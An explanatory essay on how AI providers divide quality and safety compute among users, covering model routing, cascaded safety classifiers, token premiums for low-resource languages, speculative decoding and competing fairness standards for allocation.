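# Fairness in How AI Providers Divide Safety and Quality Compute Among Users and Requests

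## What providers divide, and on what grounds

Large language models are programs that answer written requests by producing text. Most people use them through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own or rented machines, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude or Google with Gemini. Every answer takes computing power, and providers do not use the same amount for each. They send some requests to a large model and others to a small one. Some requests get minutes of preparation before the answer, though most get none. Providers also screen certain conversations for harm much more closely than the rest.

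How to divide compute fairly is a new question, but hospitals have long faced a similar one in deciding whom to see first and how much to spend on each patient. Philosophers and health economists have debated the hospital question for decades, and some of their work also applies to compute.

### What an answer costs

A model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. It produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes a fresh pass through the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training has set. The *compute* behind an answer, meaning the computation the provider spends on it, therefore grows with the size of the model and with the amount of text. Engineers often use the approximation

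compute ≈ 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters in use, T is the number of tokens, and the result counts arithmetic operations. To take an invented example, a model with 10 billion parameters that writes 300 tokens needs about 6 trillion operations. A model ten times larger that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before the same 300-token answer needs about 110 times as many. Two people can type the same question into the same box and set off bills that far apart.

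Providers can vary the spending in four ways, and the choice of model is the most obvious. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on that generation of models, the large reasoning model gpt-5-thinking answers 55% of a set of short factual questions correctly without web access, and its mini version 22%. (The mini version also gives fewer wrong answers, 26% against 40%, because it more often declines to answer. Which of the two is "worse" depends a little on what the user wanted.)

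Providers also set how long a reasoning model spends, by default, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because, it says, this covers the vast majority of use, so most people get the default. A provider can also change the default without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the standard thinking time because users preferred faster replies, and mistakenly shortened the "extended" setting too. It restored the extended setting on 4 February.

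A provider can also generate several answers to the same question and keep the best one, usually as judged by another model. OpenAI's "pro" setting for GPT-5 ran this kind of computation in parallel. Finally, a provider can vary the depth of its safety checking. A *guard model*, separate from the model that answers, classifies requests or answers as safe or harmful. It can be tiny, or it can use nearly as much compute as generating the answer.

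*Quality compute* makes an answer better, and *safety compute* prevents harm. The two overlap, because choosing which model answers a request also affects how well harm is prevented, whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models with known jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time, and the faster gpt-5-main did so 6.6% of the time.

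### One request, from the question to the answer

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two ways of matching requests to models. In *routing*, a program examines the request and picks one model for it. In *cascading*, a cheap model handles the request first, and the request is passed to a more expensive model only if the first result looks inadequate, a step called *escalation*.

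OpenAI used both ideas when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, with a router for quality and a cascade for safety. If a schoolteacher with a free account asked ChatGPT that month how vaccine makers grow the influenza virus, the router chose between gpt-5-main, the fast model, and gpt-5-thinking. It based the choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it might need and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". If the teacher had used up the free allowance, a mini version of the model answered instead. OpenAI kept training the router on real use, including how often people switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how many answers were correct.

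If the router chose gpt-5-thinking, the teacher's question would have gone through a two-stage check. OpenAI ran this check on all traffic for gpt-5-thinking and its mini version because it treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry. First, a small, fast classifier separated conversations about biology from everything else. A question about a tax return would have needed only this first check. The teacher's question is about biology, so it would have gone on to a reasoning model that compared the answer with OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats. The taxonomy runs from help with weapons, through risky work such as modifying a pathogen, to general scientific explanation. An account of how factories grow flu virus in hens' eggs would most likely count as general explanation, and the teacher would get to read it.

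The point of the arrangement is cost. If the first stage costs c₁ per request and the second costs c₂, and the first stage passes on a share f of requests, then the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

If the second stage uses 100 times as much compute as the first and checks 5% of requests, the provider uses an average of 6 units of compute per request, compared with 100 if the larger model checked everything. The first stage can have a low threshold for escalating requests because escalation leads to a closer check, not a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, about a quarter of the conversations that the classifier escalated were unrelated to biology, and it missed 4% of those that were related.

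OpenAI said more about the second stage that October, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and use to apply a written policy to content. The models are related to an internal tool named Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small classifiers select the content on biology and self-harm that Safety Reasoner then reviews. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the two models explains that reasoning takes too much time and compute to run on everything on a platform.

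OpenAI also reported that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. That figure is a peak, not an average, and it is unclear what the total includes. The share presumably falls after launch, because OpenAI starts a new model under strict policies, uses a lot of compute to apply them, and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. Still, safety and quality compute draw on the same machines, so some of that 16% could have gone into better answers.

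### What has changed since

Shortly after the router's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and the cheap Go plan on 11 December 2025, and for the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026. It said the first step was meant to maximise choice, since anyone could still select reasoning by hand. The Decoder pointed to the cost of the bigger models and to an unnamed source who blamed slow answers for a fall in daily use. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each one mattered.

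As of December 2026, the user's plan and the user's own choice mostly determine the model and reasoning level, which the router used to select. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Luna as the model for free and Go users, with a "Think" button for harder questions. The model is named GPT-5.6 Luna on that page and GPT-6 Luna in the October release notes. Plus subscribers can have the larger Sol model reason at two higher levels, and Pro subscribers get a further level and the strongest model, Astra. Business workspaces keep a setting that adds reasoning automatically. OpenAI noted in October that typing "think harder" no longer changes the reasoning level on Plus and Pro, although ChatGPT can still switch by itself for safety.

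ChatGPT's fallback to weaker models has shrunk for free users but remains for subscribers who pay $200 a month. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported that free text chats have had no daily cap since August 2026. When the $200 subscribers exhaust their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium reasoning.

Safety checking has moved towards wider coverage. With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, looking for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the compute this requires as "significant". The checks are also becoming more efficient. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, describes a cascade whose first stage includes probes, very simple classifiers that work on the internal activity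 the answering model produces anyway. The system used less than a fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that examined every exchange, and an eighth of that used by a two-stage cascade without probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that worked across all the dangerous questions. If these results hold generally, providers will find it harder to cite compute as a reason for leaving some traffic without a first check. The second stage, which uses more compute, still examines only some exchanges, so the question of who receives it remains open.

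### The grounds for spending more or less

Providers advertise expected difficulty as their ground for dividing compute. Nobody can measure a question's difficulty before answering it, so a router uses a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for difficulty. Moslem and Kelleher list several proxies that designers use: text length, word rarity, idiom, complicated syntax, the output of a classifier trained on past results, or another model's estimate.

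Providers assess the risk posed by users as well as by content. OpenAI tells developers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and that when a user may be breaking its policies, it can hold back an answer while it runs additional checks and withhold the answer if it fails them. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. An innocent question can therefore get a different response because of the user's earlier requests.

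Providers divide compute by price tier, as the plans above show, and server load affects users partly through their tier. In mid-2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Go subscribers a fixed allowance of 160 messages every three hours, after which it switched them to a mini model. Free users' allowance could vary with "market, system conditions", abuse prevention and individual usage, so their limits could tighten when servers were busy.

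On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began using inferred age to decide how ChatGPT treats users. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the age of the account, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error with a selfie. OpenAI applies stricter rules on matters such as sexual content and eating disorders to users it knows or believes to be minors. Much of the difference is in rules, not compute, though OpenAI also adds safeguards around the model. Providers can also divide users by vulnerability. The GPT-5 router, for example, sent people who showed signs of distress to other models.

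Language and dialect can affect every item on this list, even though neither is on it and a provider could sincerely deny using either. Suppose the teacher writes in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. A router that treats rare words as a sign of difficulty may count words that are ordinary to the teacher but were rare in its training text. The same can happen with a dialect of English. The first-stage safety classifier has to recognise biology in a *low-resource language*, one with little text and few labelled examples for training and testing models. The same content often takes more tokens in such a language, which raises the bill for a developer who pays by the token. Free users' limits depend partly on their "market", which correlates with country and therefore with language. The link to inferred age is the weakest. OpenAI does not list language among its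 signals, but hours of activity and habits of use may well differ between communities.

### Spending now and investment earlier

Extra compute on the request can make up for only part of a disadvantage that goes back to training. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard happens to contain a good illustration. The company ran several models on an exam of multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, and let each model reason at three levels of effort. These are the percentages of correct answers for gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the general models underneath the two safeguard models:

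| Model | Reasoning effort | Spanish | Yoruba | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | low | 80.6 | 49.7 | 30.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 84.6 | 58.1 | 26.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 85.9 | 62.4 | 23.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | low | 75.0 | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | medium | 79.7 | 45.8 | 33.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | high | 81.2 | 50.1 | 31.1 |

On the larger model, going from low to high reasoning effort adds 12.7 points in Yoruba and 5.3 in Spanish, which closes about a quarter of the gap between them. Even if a provider used high effort for Yoruba and low effort for Spanish, the gap would still be 18 points. The larger model at high effort in Yoruba does worse than the smaller model at low effort in Spanish.

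The remaining gap must come from something other than the request. The most likely source is earlier investment, including how much Yoruba text went into training and how much anyone tested and corrected the model in Yoruba. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not break the gap down by cause, but bad test questions are a less likely explanation because professionals translated the exam. The exam measures knowledge in a chat setting, and OpenAI warns that it does not directly show how well the safeguard models classify harmful content, so these scores cannot be used to judge how well the safety check works in Yoruba.

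The distinction matters for blame as well as for engineering. A provider can change the default reasoning time in an afternoon. OpenAI changed it in January 2026, for some users by accident. Collecting and labelling text in a language takes much longer, and for some languages the text may barely exist. Complaints about the reasoning setting and the training data can therefore concern the same bad answer but require different remedies, on different timescales.

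### Which differences need a justification, and to whom?

Many differences need no justification. If a small model converts miles to kilometres as well as a large one, the person who got the small model has lost nothing. The differences that seem to need it are those that leave someone worse off. The answer may be poorer, the safeguards may let through a harmful answer they should have prevented (*under-protection*), or the provider may withhold an answer to a legitimate request (*wrongful refusal*). Spending to reduce one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a stricter check on biology questions protects the public but also blocks more teachers with legitimate questions.

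The argument that a company owes nobody an account of how it uses its own machines has some force for quality, since people accept that a seller gives more to those who pay more, at least for things they can do without. It is much less convincing for safeguards, partly because the person harmed by a weak one is often not the customer. If a guard model misses a request for help with a weapon because it came in a language the model handles badly, the victims may never have used ChatGPT, and a justification that satisfied every subscriber would not take them into account.

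A provider might have to justify how it divides compute to users who get worse replies, users whose legitimate questions go unanswered, strangers put at risk by a missed warning, and other customers whose answers could have been better if less compute had gone to safety checks. These groups will not all accept the same reasons, and most are poorly placed to ask for any because they cannot see how the compute is divided. When the GPT-5 router drew attention in August 2025, William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining models dated from around 2018 and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 had also routed requests.

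## Equal compute, equal service and equal results

Anyone who complains of getting less than other users has to specify what they are getting less of. A provider can spend the same compute on everyone, give everyone the same service for their money, or try to make everyone's answers equally good. Doing one usually rules out the others. The conflict is easiest to measure by comparing languages, because researchers can ask the same model the same question in dozens of them.

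### What an equal share could mean

*Equal compute* means that the provider spends the same number of operations on comparable requests. The version for groups is *allocation parity*, which means that the provider spends the same average compute on comparable requests from each group, or escalates them at the same rate. If lawyers ask harder questions than cooks do, a higher average for lawyers does not show that the provider favors them, so a test has to hold the content of the questions fixed.

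*Equal service* means the same speed, price and usable length of reasoning for the same content. Usable length is how much reasoning fits under a limit, measured by content rather than tokens.

*Equal results* means that the answers are equally good or equally safe. For groups, this is called *outcome parity*, where each group gets the same share of correct answers or, for safeguards, the same rates of under-protection and wrongful refusal.

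Let f(C) be the share of questions a model answers correctly when it spends compute C on each, and let f differ between languages. Allocation parity between English and Assamese, a language of north-east India, then requires

C(English) = C(Assamese),

while outcome parity requires

f_English(C(English)) = f_Assamese(C(Assamese)).

Both can hold at once only where the two curves happen to meet.

Suppose an English speaker and an Assamese speaker ask the same question, and the provider allows each 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Both get the same compute, about 40 trillion operations on a model with 10 billion parameters. But Assamese needs twice as many tokens as English for the same content, at least with GPT-5's tokenizer. If the reasoning takes 1,500 tokens in English, the model finishes within the limit. The same reasoning takes 3,000 tokens in Assamese, so the limit cuts it off two-thirds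 of the way through.

The provider could make the usable length equal by raising the Assamese limit to 4,000 tokens. That would double the maximum compute for an Assamese question. It would also roughly double the longest wait and the largest reasoning bill for a developer who pays by the token. Equal service in length therefore conflicts with equal service in waiting time and price, unless the provider also discounts Assamese tokens and runs them on faster machines.

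The example assumes that the model reasons in the user's language. Many models switch to English instead, and then the user's language inflates only the question and the answer. How far the example holds in practice is therefore an empirical question.

### How many tokens the same sentence takes

The *token premium* of a language is the number of tokens a text takes in that language divided by the number the same text takes in English. It comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Designers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from text that is mostly English, so the tokenizer gives common English words one token each, while it splits words in rarer scripts into single characters or even pieces of characters.

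In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences for each of 25 combinations of Indian language and script. The table gives some of the premiums for three tokenizers. OpenAI also uses the GPT-4o tokenizer for GPT-5, and Sarvam-105B is a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-105B |
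|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Assamese | 6.29 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's change of tokenizer cut the Hindi premium by two-thirds but made the Santali premium slightly worse. Sarvam's tokenizer keeps the premium at 2.5 or below for every language in the study, so a premium of 5 or 13 results from design decisions rather than from anything inherent in Odia or Santali. The three researchers work for Havon AI, which has its own tokenizer, but they left it out of this comparison, and anyone can repeat the counts. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), languages in the Ethiopic script, such as Amharic, carry a premium of 7.36 on the GPT-4o tokenizer and 2.47 on that of Google's Gemma 4. All four tokenizers in that paper do about equally badly on N'Ko, a West African script.

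Arimbur and colleagues estimated what the premium would cost for a hypothetical customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. On GPT-5 mini, the bot would cost about 9,400 rupees in English and 47,300 in Odia. The Odia bot could also fit only a fifth as much text in its context window, because providers set that limit in tokens too. A developer can avoid much of the extra cost by switching to Sarvam-105B, where the Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees, but the comparison doesn't cover the quality of the answers. On a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra tokens, but the user still has to wait for them.

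Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out that the time and energy a token takes depend on the hardware and software. They also list four things that a simple comparison of resource use fails to separate: the tokens in the question, the length of the reasoning, the resources used to write the answer, and whether the model succeeded within its limit. Their paper, *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, is a plan for an experiment and does not yet report results.

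### The same exam in 43 languages

Sapenov and Savelka (2026) measured both cost and accuracy in *mmPISA-bench*. They used 25 multiple-choice questions, 11 in mathematics and 14 in reading, from PISA, the OECD's international tests for 15-year-olds. PISA suits the purpose because the OECD works hard to make its translations equivalent. The researchers tested the official versions in 43 languages, along with machine translations. They put each question five times to GPT-5.1 and Claude, each at five reasoning settings, for a total of 107,500 requests. The Claude model was Opus 4.5, except at the setting without reasoning, where they used the smaller Haiku 4.5.

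At the highest reasoning setting, Claude averaged 96.6% accuracy and GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7%, and neither fell below 88% in any language. Costs varied much more. Thai was the most expensive language for Claude relative to English. It took 2.71 times as many input tokens and 2.01 times as many output tokens, and cost 2.22 times as much, while accuracy was 5.1 percentage points lower. GPT-5.1 cost 1.69 times as much in Greek as in German and scored 5.3 points lower. Across all the languages, higher cost was moderately correlated with lower accuracy (−0.48 for Claude and −0.34 for GPT-5.1).

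The cost figures are more reliable than the accuracy figures. With 25 questions, each is worth 4 points, so a 5.1-point gap is little more than one question. GPT-5.1 scored the same in Thai and English at the highest setting, and did better in Thai with no reasoning. The choice of languages also makes the models look better. It includes Kazakh and Icelandic but omits Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and other studies tend to find the largest gaps in languages like the omitted ones.

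Reasoning helped users much more in some languages than in others. GPT-5.1 gained 20 points in English, 25.6 in Hebrew and 6.4 in Bulgarian when it went from no reasoning to the highest setting. Some of that spread must be noise, and Bulgarian started from a higher score. The models also sometimes reasoned in a language that was neither English nor the language of the question. Sapenov and Savelka noticed Claude working through Kazakh questions partly in Russian, which they could spot because one of them reads both.

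### Does longer reasoning help every language?

Early evidence suggested that longer reasoning helps much more in English than in other languages. In *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) assembled competition mathematics problems in 55 languages and made a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reason for longer. On problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, accuracy rose by 20 points in English and by an average of 1.94 points in the other languages. There were only 30 AIME problems per language, so the English gain amounts to six problems, and a different set might have produced a smaller gain.

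Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, replied that the model was too small. They raised the reasoning limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages. Outside English, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.8 points on average and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 9.4. The larger reasoning model scored higher than the ordinary model it was trained from, by 16.8 points in Swahili, 10.4 in English and 7.2 in Telugu, so the gap with English narrowed for Swahili and widened for Telugu. Swahili still reached only 57%, compared with 92% for English. Outside science and mathematics the benefit was inconsistent, and longer reasoning sometimes made results worse on questions about local customs. Bajpai (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, also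 found that gains varied considerably between languages, using two other models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, in effect tested the Assamese example, with Thai. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on MGSM and cut it off at different numbers of tokens. Then they gave Thai a limit 2.55 times as high, to match its token premium. For comparison, they had the model translate each problem into English and solve it there, under the original limit. These are the percentages of correct answers:

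| Token limit | Reasoning in Thai | In Thai, limit raised 2.55 times | Translating into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6.2 | 45.1 | 47.8 |
| 512 | 38.4 | 47.2 | 86.8 |
| 1,024 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 87.9 |

At 256 tokens, the allowance for Thai adds 38.9 points, because most of the Thai answers were unfinished when they reached the limit. A second run with fresh answers gave 38.6. At 1,024 tokens, the allowance adds almost nothing, yet a gap of about 41 points remains. The token premium therefore harms answers mainly when limits are tight, and something else holds Thai back when the limit is generous. Goyal and Ray do not call the remaining gap a deficit in reasoning, because translating first changes the prompt and the format as well as the language.

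The last column suggests a remedy, which is to let models reason in English whatever language the user speaks. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) found that making a 32-billion-parameter model reason in the language of the question instead of English lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics by 28.8% on average over nine languages. But the model has to understand the question first. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) found that translation mistakes accounted for 77% of a model's wrong answers when it reasoned in English about problems in low-resource languages, against 30% in high-resource ones. These shares are rough because another model classified the errors. Users who do not read English also cannot check the reasoning.

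For recalling facts, the best use of extra compute may be to ask again in another language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) compares using tokens for more attempts in the user's own language with using them for attempts in several languages. Trying several languages was more accurate at every level of token use.

Training can improve results more than a longer token limit does. In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 mathematics problems translated into 17 African languages, with the English versions and solutions as guidance. They counted a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts was right. Before training, the largest model solved 14.7% of problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 19.4% with 4,096. After training, it solved 18.1% and 23.6%. A modest amount of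 training therefore helped the largest model nearly as much as quadrupling the limit on every request, and it helped the smallest model more. The researchers' suggestion that training makes extra reasoning more productive is less clearly supported, because the middle-sized model gained less from a longer limit after training than before. Even with 12 attempts per problem, a score of 23.6% is very low for school mathematics.

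### The same answer, more slowly

Service can be unequal even when the method behind it leaves the quality of answers untouched. Providers often speed up a large model with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses ahead and the large one checks the guesses:

1. A small, cheap model, the drafter, writes the next few tokens.
2. The large model, the verifier, checks them all in a single pass. Writing them itself would take one pass per token.
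3. The verifier goes through the draft in order, comparing the probability p that it gives each token with the probability q that the drafter gave it. It accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection it throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, favouring tokens that the drafter had rated too low. If it accepts the whole draft, the same pass yields one extra token. Then the drafter starts again.

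This rule gives the text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Only the speed changes, and it depends on the acceptance rate α, the average chance that the verifier accepts a drafted token. If the drafter writes γ tokens at a time, and each takes it a fraction c of the time of one verifier pass, then

speed-up = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γc)).

Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, measured acceptance rates on MGSM with two small Qwen models and found a gap of 13% between the fastest and the slowest language. Japanese was the slowest and least accurate. With an older pair of models, the verifier accepted 62.5% of English tokens and 54.5% of Japanese ones. If the drafter writes four tokens at a time and takes a tenth as long per token as the verifier, the formula gives speed-ups of about 1.72 for English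 and 1.49 for Japanese. A reply that would otherwise take a minute then arrives in about 35 seconds in English and 40 in Japanese. Any token premium adds to this difference.

Each round of drafting and checking uses the same amount of compute, but at those acceptance rates it yields about 2.4 tokens in English and 2.1 in Japanese. Each Japanese token therefore takes roughly 15% more compute, yet Japanese speakers still wait longer. A record of compute per token would make them look as if they were favoured.

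This happens because the drafter predicts some languages badly, often those that were rare in its training. Sandler and colleagues therefore retrain only the drafter, weighting each language by how much worse the drafter matches the verifier in it than in the best-matched language. The best-matched language gets a weight of zero, so the method does not aim to slow it down. The verifier is unchanged, so the quality of the answers stays the same. The variance of acceptance rates fell by 20% on average, and the researchers' own measure of unfairness fell by 12%. They tested the method on small open models in English, Spanish, Russian, Mandarin and German, all of which have plenty of text available. It is unknown whether the method would help as much with Telugu, or with the drafters that large providers use.

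### Where each standard breaks down

The advantage of equal compute is that a provider can check it from its own records, without deciding what a good answer is. Its weakness shows in the Thai results at 256 tokens, where an identical limit meant failure on more than nine problems in ten. The company that sets the limit usually also chose the tokenizer, and so decided how many tokens people would need. Another choice could have brought the Odia premium down from 5 to 1.4. This weakens the defence that providers did not decide which languages fill the internet and can only be asked to treat every request alike.

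Equal results is the most attractive standard, since people want good answers, not operations as such. As a rule for allocating compute to requests, though, it can require adding compute without limit. In the notation above, if f_Assamese levels off below f_English(C(English)), no amount of compute achieves parity. Results do level off in practice. When Goyal and Ray raised the Thai limit from 1,024 to 2,611 tokens, only 3 of 2,000 attempts became correct. In OpenAI's exam results for gpt-oss-120b, the second increase in reasoning effort added only about half as much in Yoruba as the first. If each further increase halved the gain again, Yoruba would level off at around 67%, well below Spanish at low effort. A provider required to equalise results would keep adding compute to Yoruba requests for almost no gain, using machines that could have helped someone else.

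A provider could also equalize results by making them worse for everyone. With a limit of 128 tokens, the gap between solving in Thai and translating first was less than one point, because both methods got fewer than 1% of the problems right. Outcome parity is much more useful for judging a provider's work as a whole, including training. A persistent gap shows where to invest, even when it would be pointless to keep spending extra compute on each request.

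Equal service avoids both extremes, but whether service is equal depends on the unit used to measure it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model retrained to reason in Greek, which used 150 words of reasoning instead of 1,010 and was just as accurate. But Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, and in one of the two model families tested, the version that reasoned in Greek cost more to run than the original that reasoned in English. Barua and colleagues also found that the unit mattered when they compared reasoning length and accuracy across languages. Languages with longer reasoning did much worse when they measured length in tokens (correlations of −0.82 and −0.92 for two models), but most of the relationship disappeared when they used bytes, the basic units in which computers store text (−0.16 and −0.36).

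Even the correction for the token premium depends on how one measures it. Based on translated sentences, the factor is 2.55 for Thai and 1.94 for Swahili. Based on the length of the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote, it is 2.04 for Thai and 1.18 for Swahili. A provider that promised equal usable reasoning would have to pick one measure, and somebody could reasonably object to the choice. But all four figures are above 1, so uncertainty about the right allowance is a poor reason for making none.

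### Persons, requests and choice

All of these standards compare requests, but a request has no interests and cannot be wronged. If fairness is owed to anyone, it is owed to the people who send the requests. Equality between requests also favors people who send more of them. If two subscribers pay the same, but one sends 10 requests a month and the other sends 1,000, equal compute per request gives the heavier user a hundred times as much compute. A user can also get ten shares of compute by splitting one question into ten requests.

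Equality between persons also has an odd consequence. To give both subscribers the same total, the provider would have to use a hundred times as much compute on each of the light user's requests, even unit conversions, or ration the heavy user to almost nothing. The natural objection is that unequal totals wrong neither subscriber, because people decide for themselves how much to use the service. Someone who rarely opens ChatGPT has no more complaint than someone who rarely visits the public library.

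The objection counts against equal consumption but not against equal access. People can have an equal right to a service and use it to very different extents, which is roughly what a subscription with a fixed allowance provides. Whether access is equal also depends on the unit of the allowance. An allowance measured in messages, like the one OpenAI gave Plus and Go subscribers, counts a message in Assamese as one message. An allowance measured in tokens would give the Assamese speaker half as much use each month, even if every request were treated equally.

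How much people use a service is not purely a matter of choice either. Someone who gets slow, poor answers in Assamese may stop asking, and the provider's records will then show low demand. Nobody chooses a first language, and not everyone can switch to English. A difference in total use seems harmless when it comes from different interests or habits, but much less so when bad service caused it. A provider would have trouble telling from its records which of these caused the difference.

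A provider would also have trouble counting people, because it deals with accounts. A family may share one account, and an enthusiast may have three. A developer's single account may send questions from thousands of people whom the provider can't tell apart, some of them writing in languages that cost the developer five times as much to serve.

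## Spending compute where it helps most

Most researchers who study how to divide compute try to get as many good answers as they can from a fixed budget, without aiming for any kind of equality. A provider that does the same will give people unequal shares on purpose. It has a serious argument for doing so, because an equal split usually produces fewer correct answers in total.

### The rule and the greedy method

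Suppose n requests arrive and the provider can spend B units of compute on them altogether. A unit might be one attempt at an answer. If request i gets bᵢ units, let qᵢ(bᵢ) be the expected quality of its answer, for example the chance that it is correct. The rule is to choose the bᵢ so as to

maximise q₁(b₁) + q₂(b₂) + … + qₙ(bₙ), subject to b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

The *marginal gain* of a unit is the quality it adds, qᵢ(bᵢ + 1) − qᵢ(bᵢ). The *greedy method* spends the budget one unit at a time:

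1. For every request, estimate the marginal gain of its next unit.
2. Give one unit to the request with the largest marginal gain.
3. Update that request's marginal gain and repeat until the budget runs out.

Giving each unit of compute to the request that gains most from it produces the highest possible total gain if every request has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds no more than the one before. With a budget of B units, the provider then collects the B largest gains available. Without diminishing returns, this method can miss the highest total. If a model needs 1,500 tokens to finish its reasoning in Thai, the first 500 may add nothing, and a provider that looks only one step ahead would never allocate the rest.

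If some requests take more compute than others, the provider has to compare the expected gain per unit of compute. A request in Odia that takes five times as many tokens as the same request in English then needs about five times the expected gain to get the same priority.

### Three requests and six attempts

Ana, Ben and Carla each send one request. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 0.1 for Carla. Attempts are independent, a checker recognises any correct answer, and the provider has to fix the number of attempts in advance. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then b attempts produce at least one success with probability

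q(b) = 1 − (1 − p)^b,

and one more attempt after that adds p(1 − p)^b. These are the gains:

| Attempt | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| 3rd | 0.032 | 0.144 | 0.081 |
| 4th | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.073 |

With six attempts to divide, the provider takes the six largest numbers: 0.8, 0.4, 0.24, 0.16, 0.144 and 0.1. Ana gets two attempts, Ben three and Carla one. Their chances of a correct answer are 0.96, 0.784 and 0.10, which add up to 1.844 correct answers on average. An equal split gives them 0.96, 0.64 and 0.19, or 1.79 in total. The improvement comes from moving one attempt from Carla to Ben. With only five attempts, Carla gets none.

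A larger budget reverses the pattern. With 20 attempts, the greedy method gives Ana 3, Ben 5 and Carla 12, because Ana and Ben are almost certain to get an answer with that many and more would help them little.

Carla also does better if the provider can stop working on a request as soon as the checker accepts an answer. A provider that knew the three probabilities would work on Ana's request until it succeeded, then on Ben's, and use any remaining attempts on Carla's. Six attempts would then produce about 2.13 correct answers on average, and Carla's chance would rise from 10% to 22%. Some of the conflict between the three therefore comes from having to divide the attempts in advance. Software can check many answers in programming and mathematics this way, but not a letter to a landlord.

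### What happens when researchers try it

In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) put the greedy method into practice by training small predictors that use the model's internal representation of a request to estimate the marginal gains before it answers. In mathematics, their method matched the success rate of an equal split with 25–50% less compute, at budgets averaging eight or more attempts per problem. On real chatbot conversations, it saved only 0–10%. Chat is the closest of their tests to everyday use, so the efficiency case for unequal numbers of attempts looks fairly weak there. Routing did better, matching the quality of the more compute-intensive of two options while using it for 50–75% of requests. All the models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so the savings could differ for the models that providers now run.

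The results also show that the smallest budgets went mostly to problems the predictor rated easy or medium, while the largest went mostly to those it rated hard.

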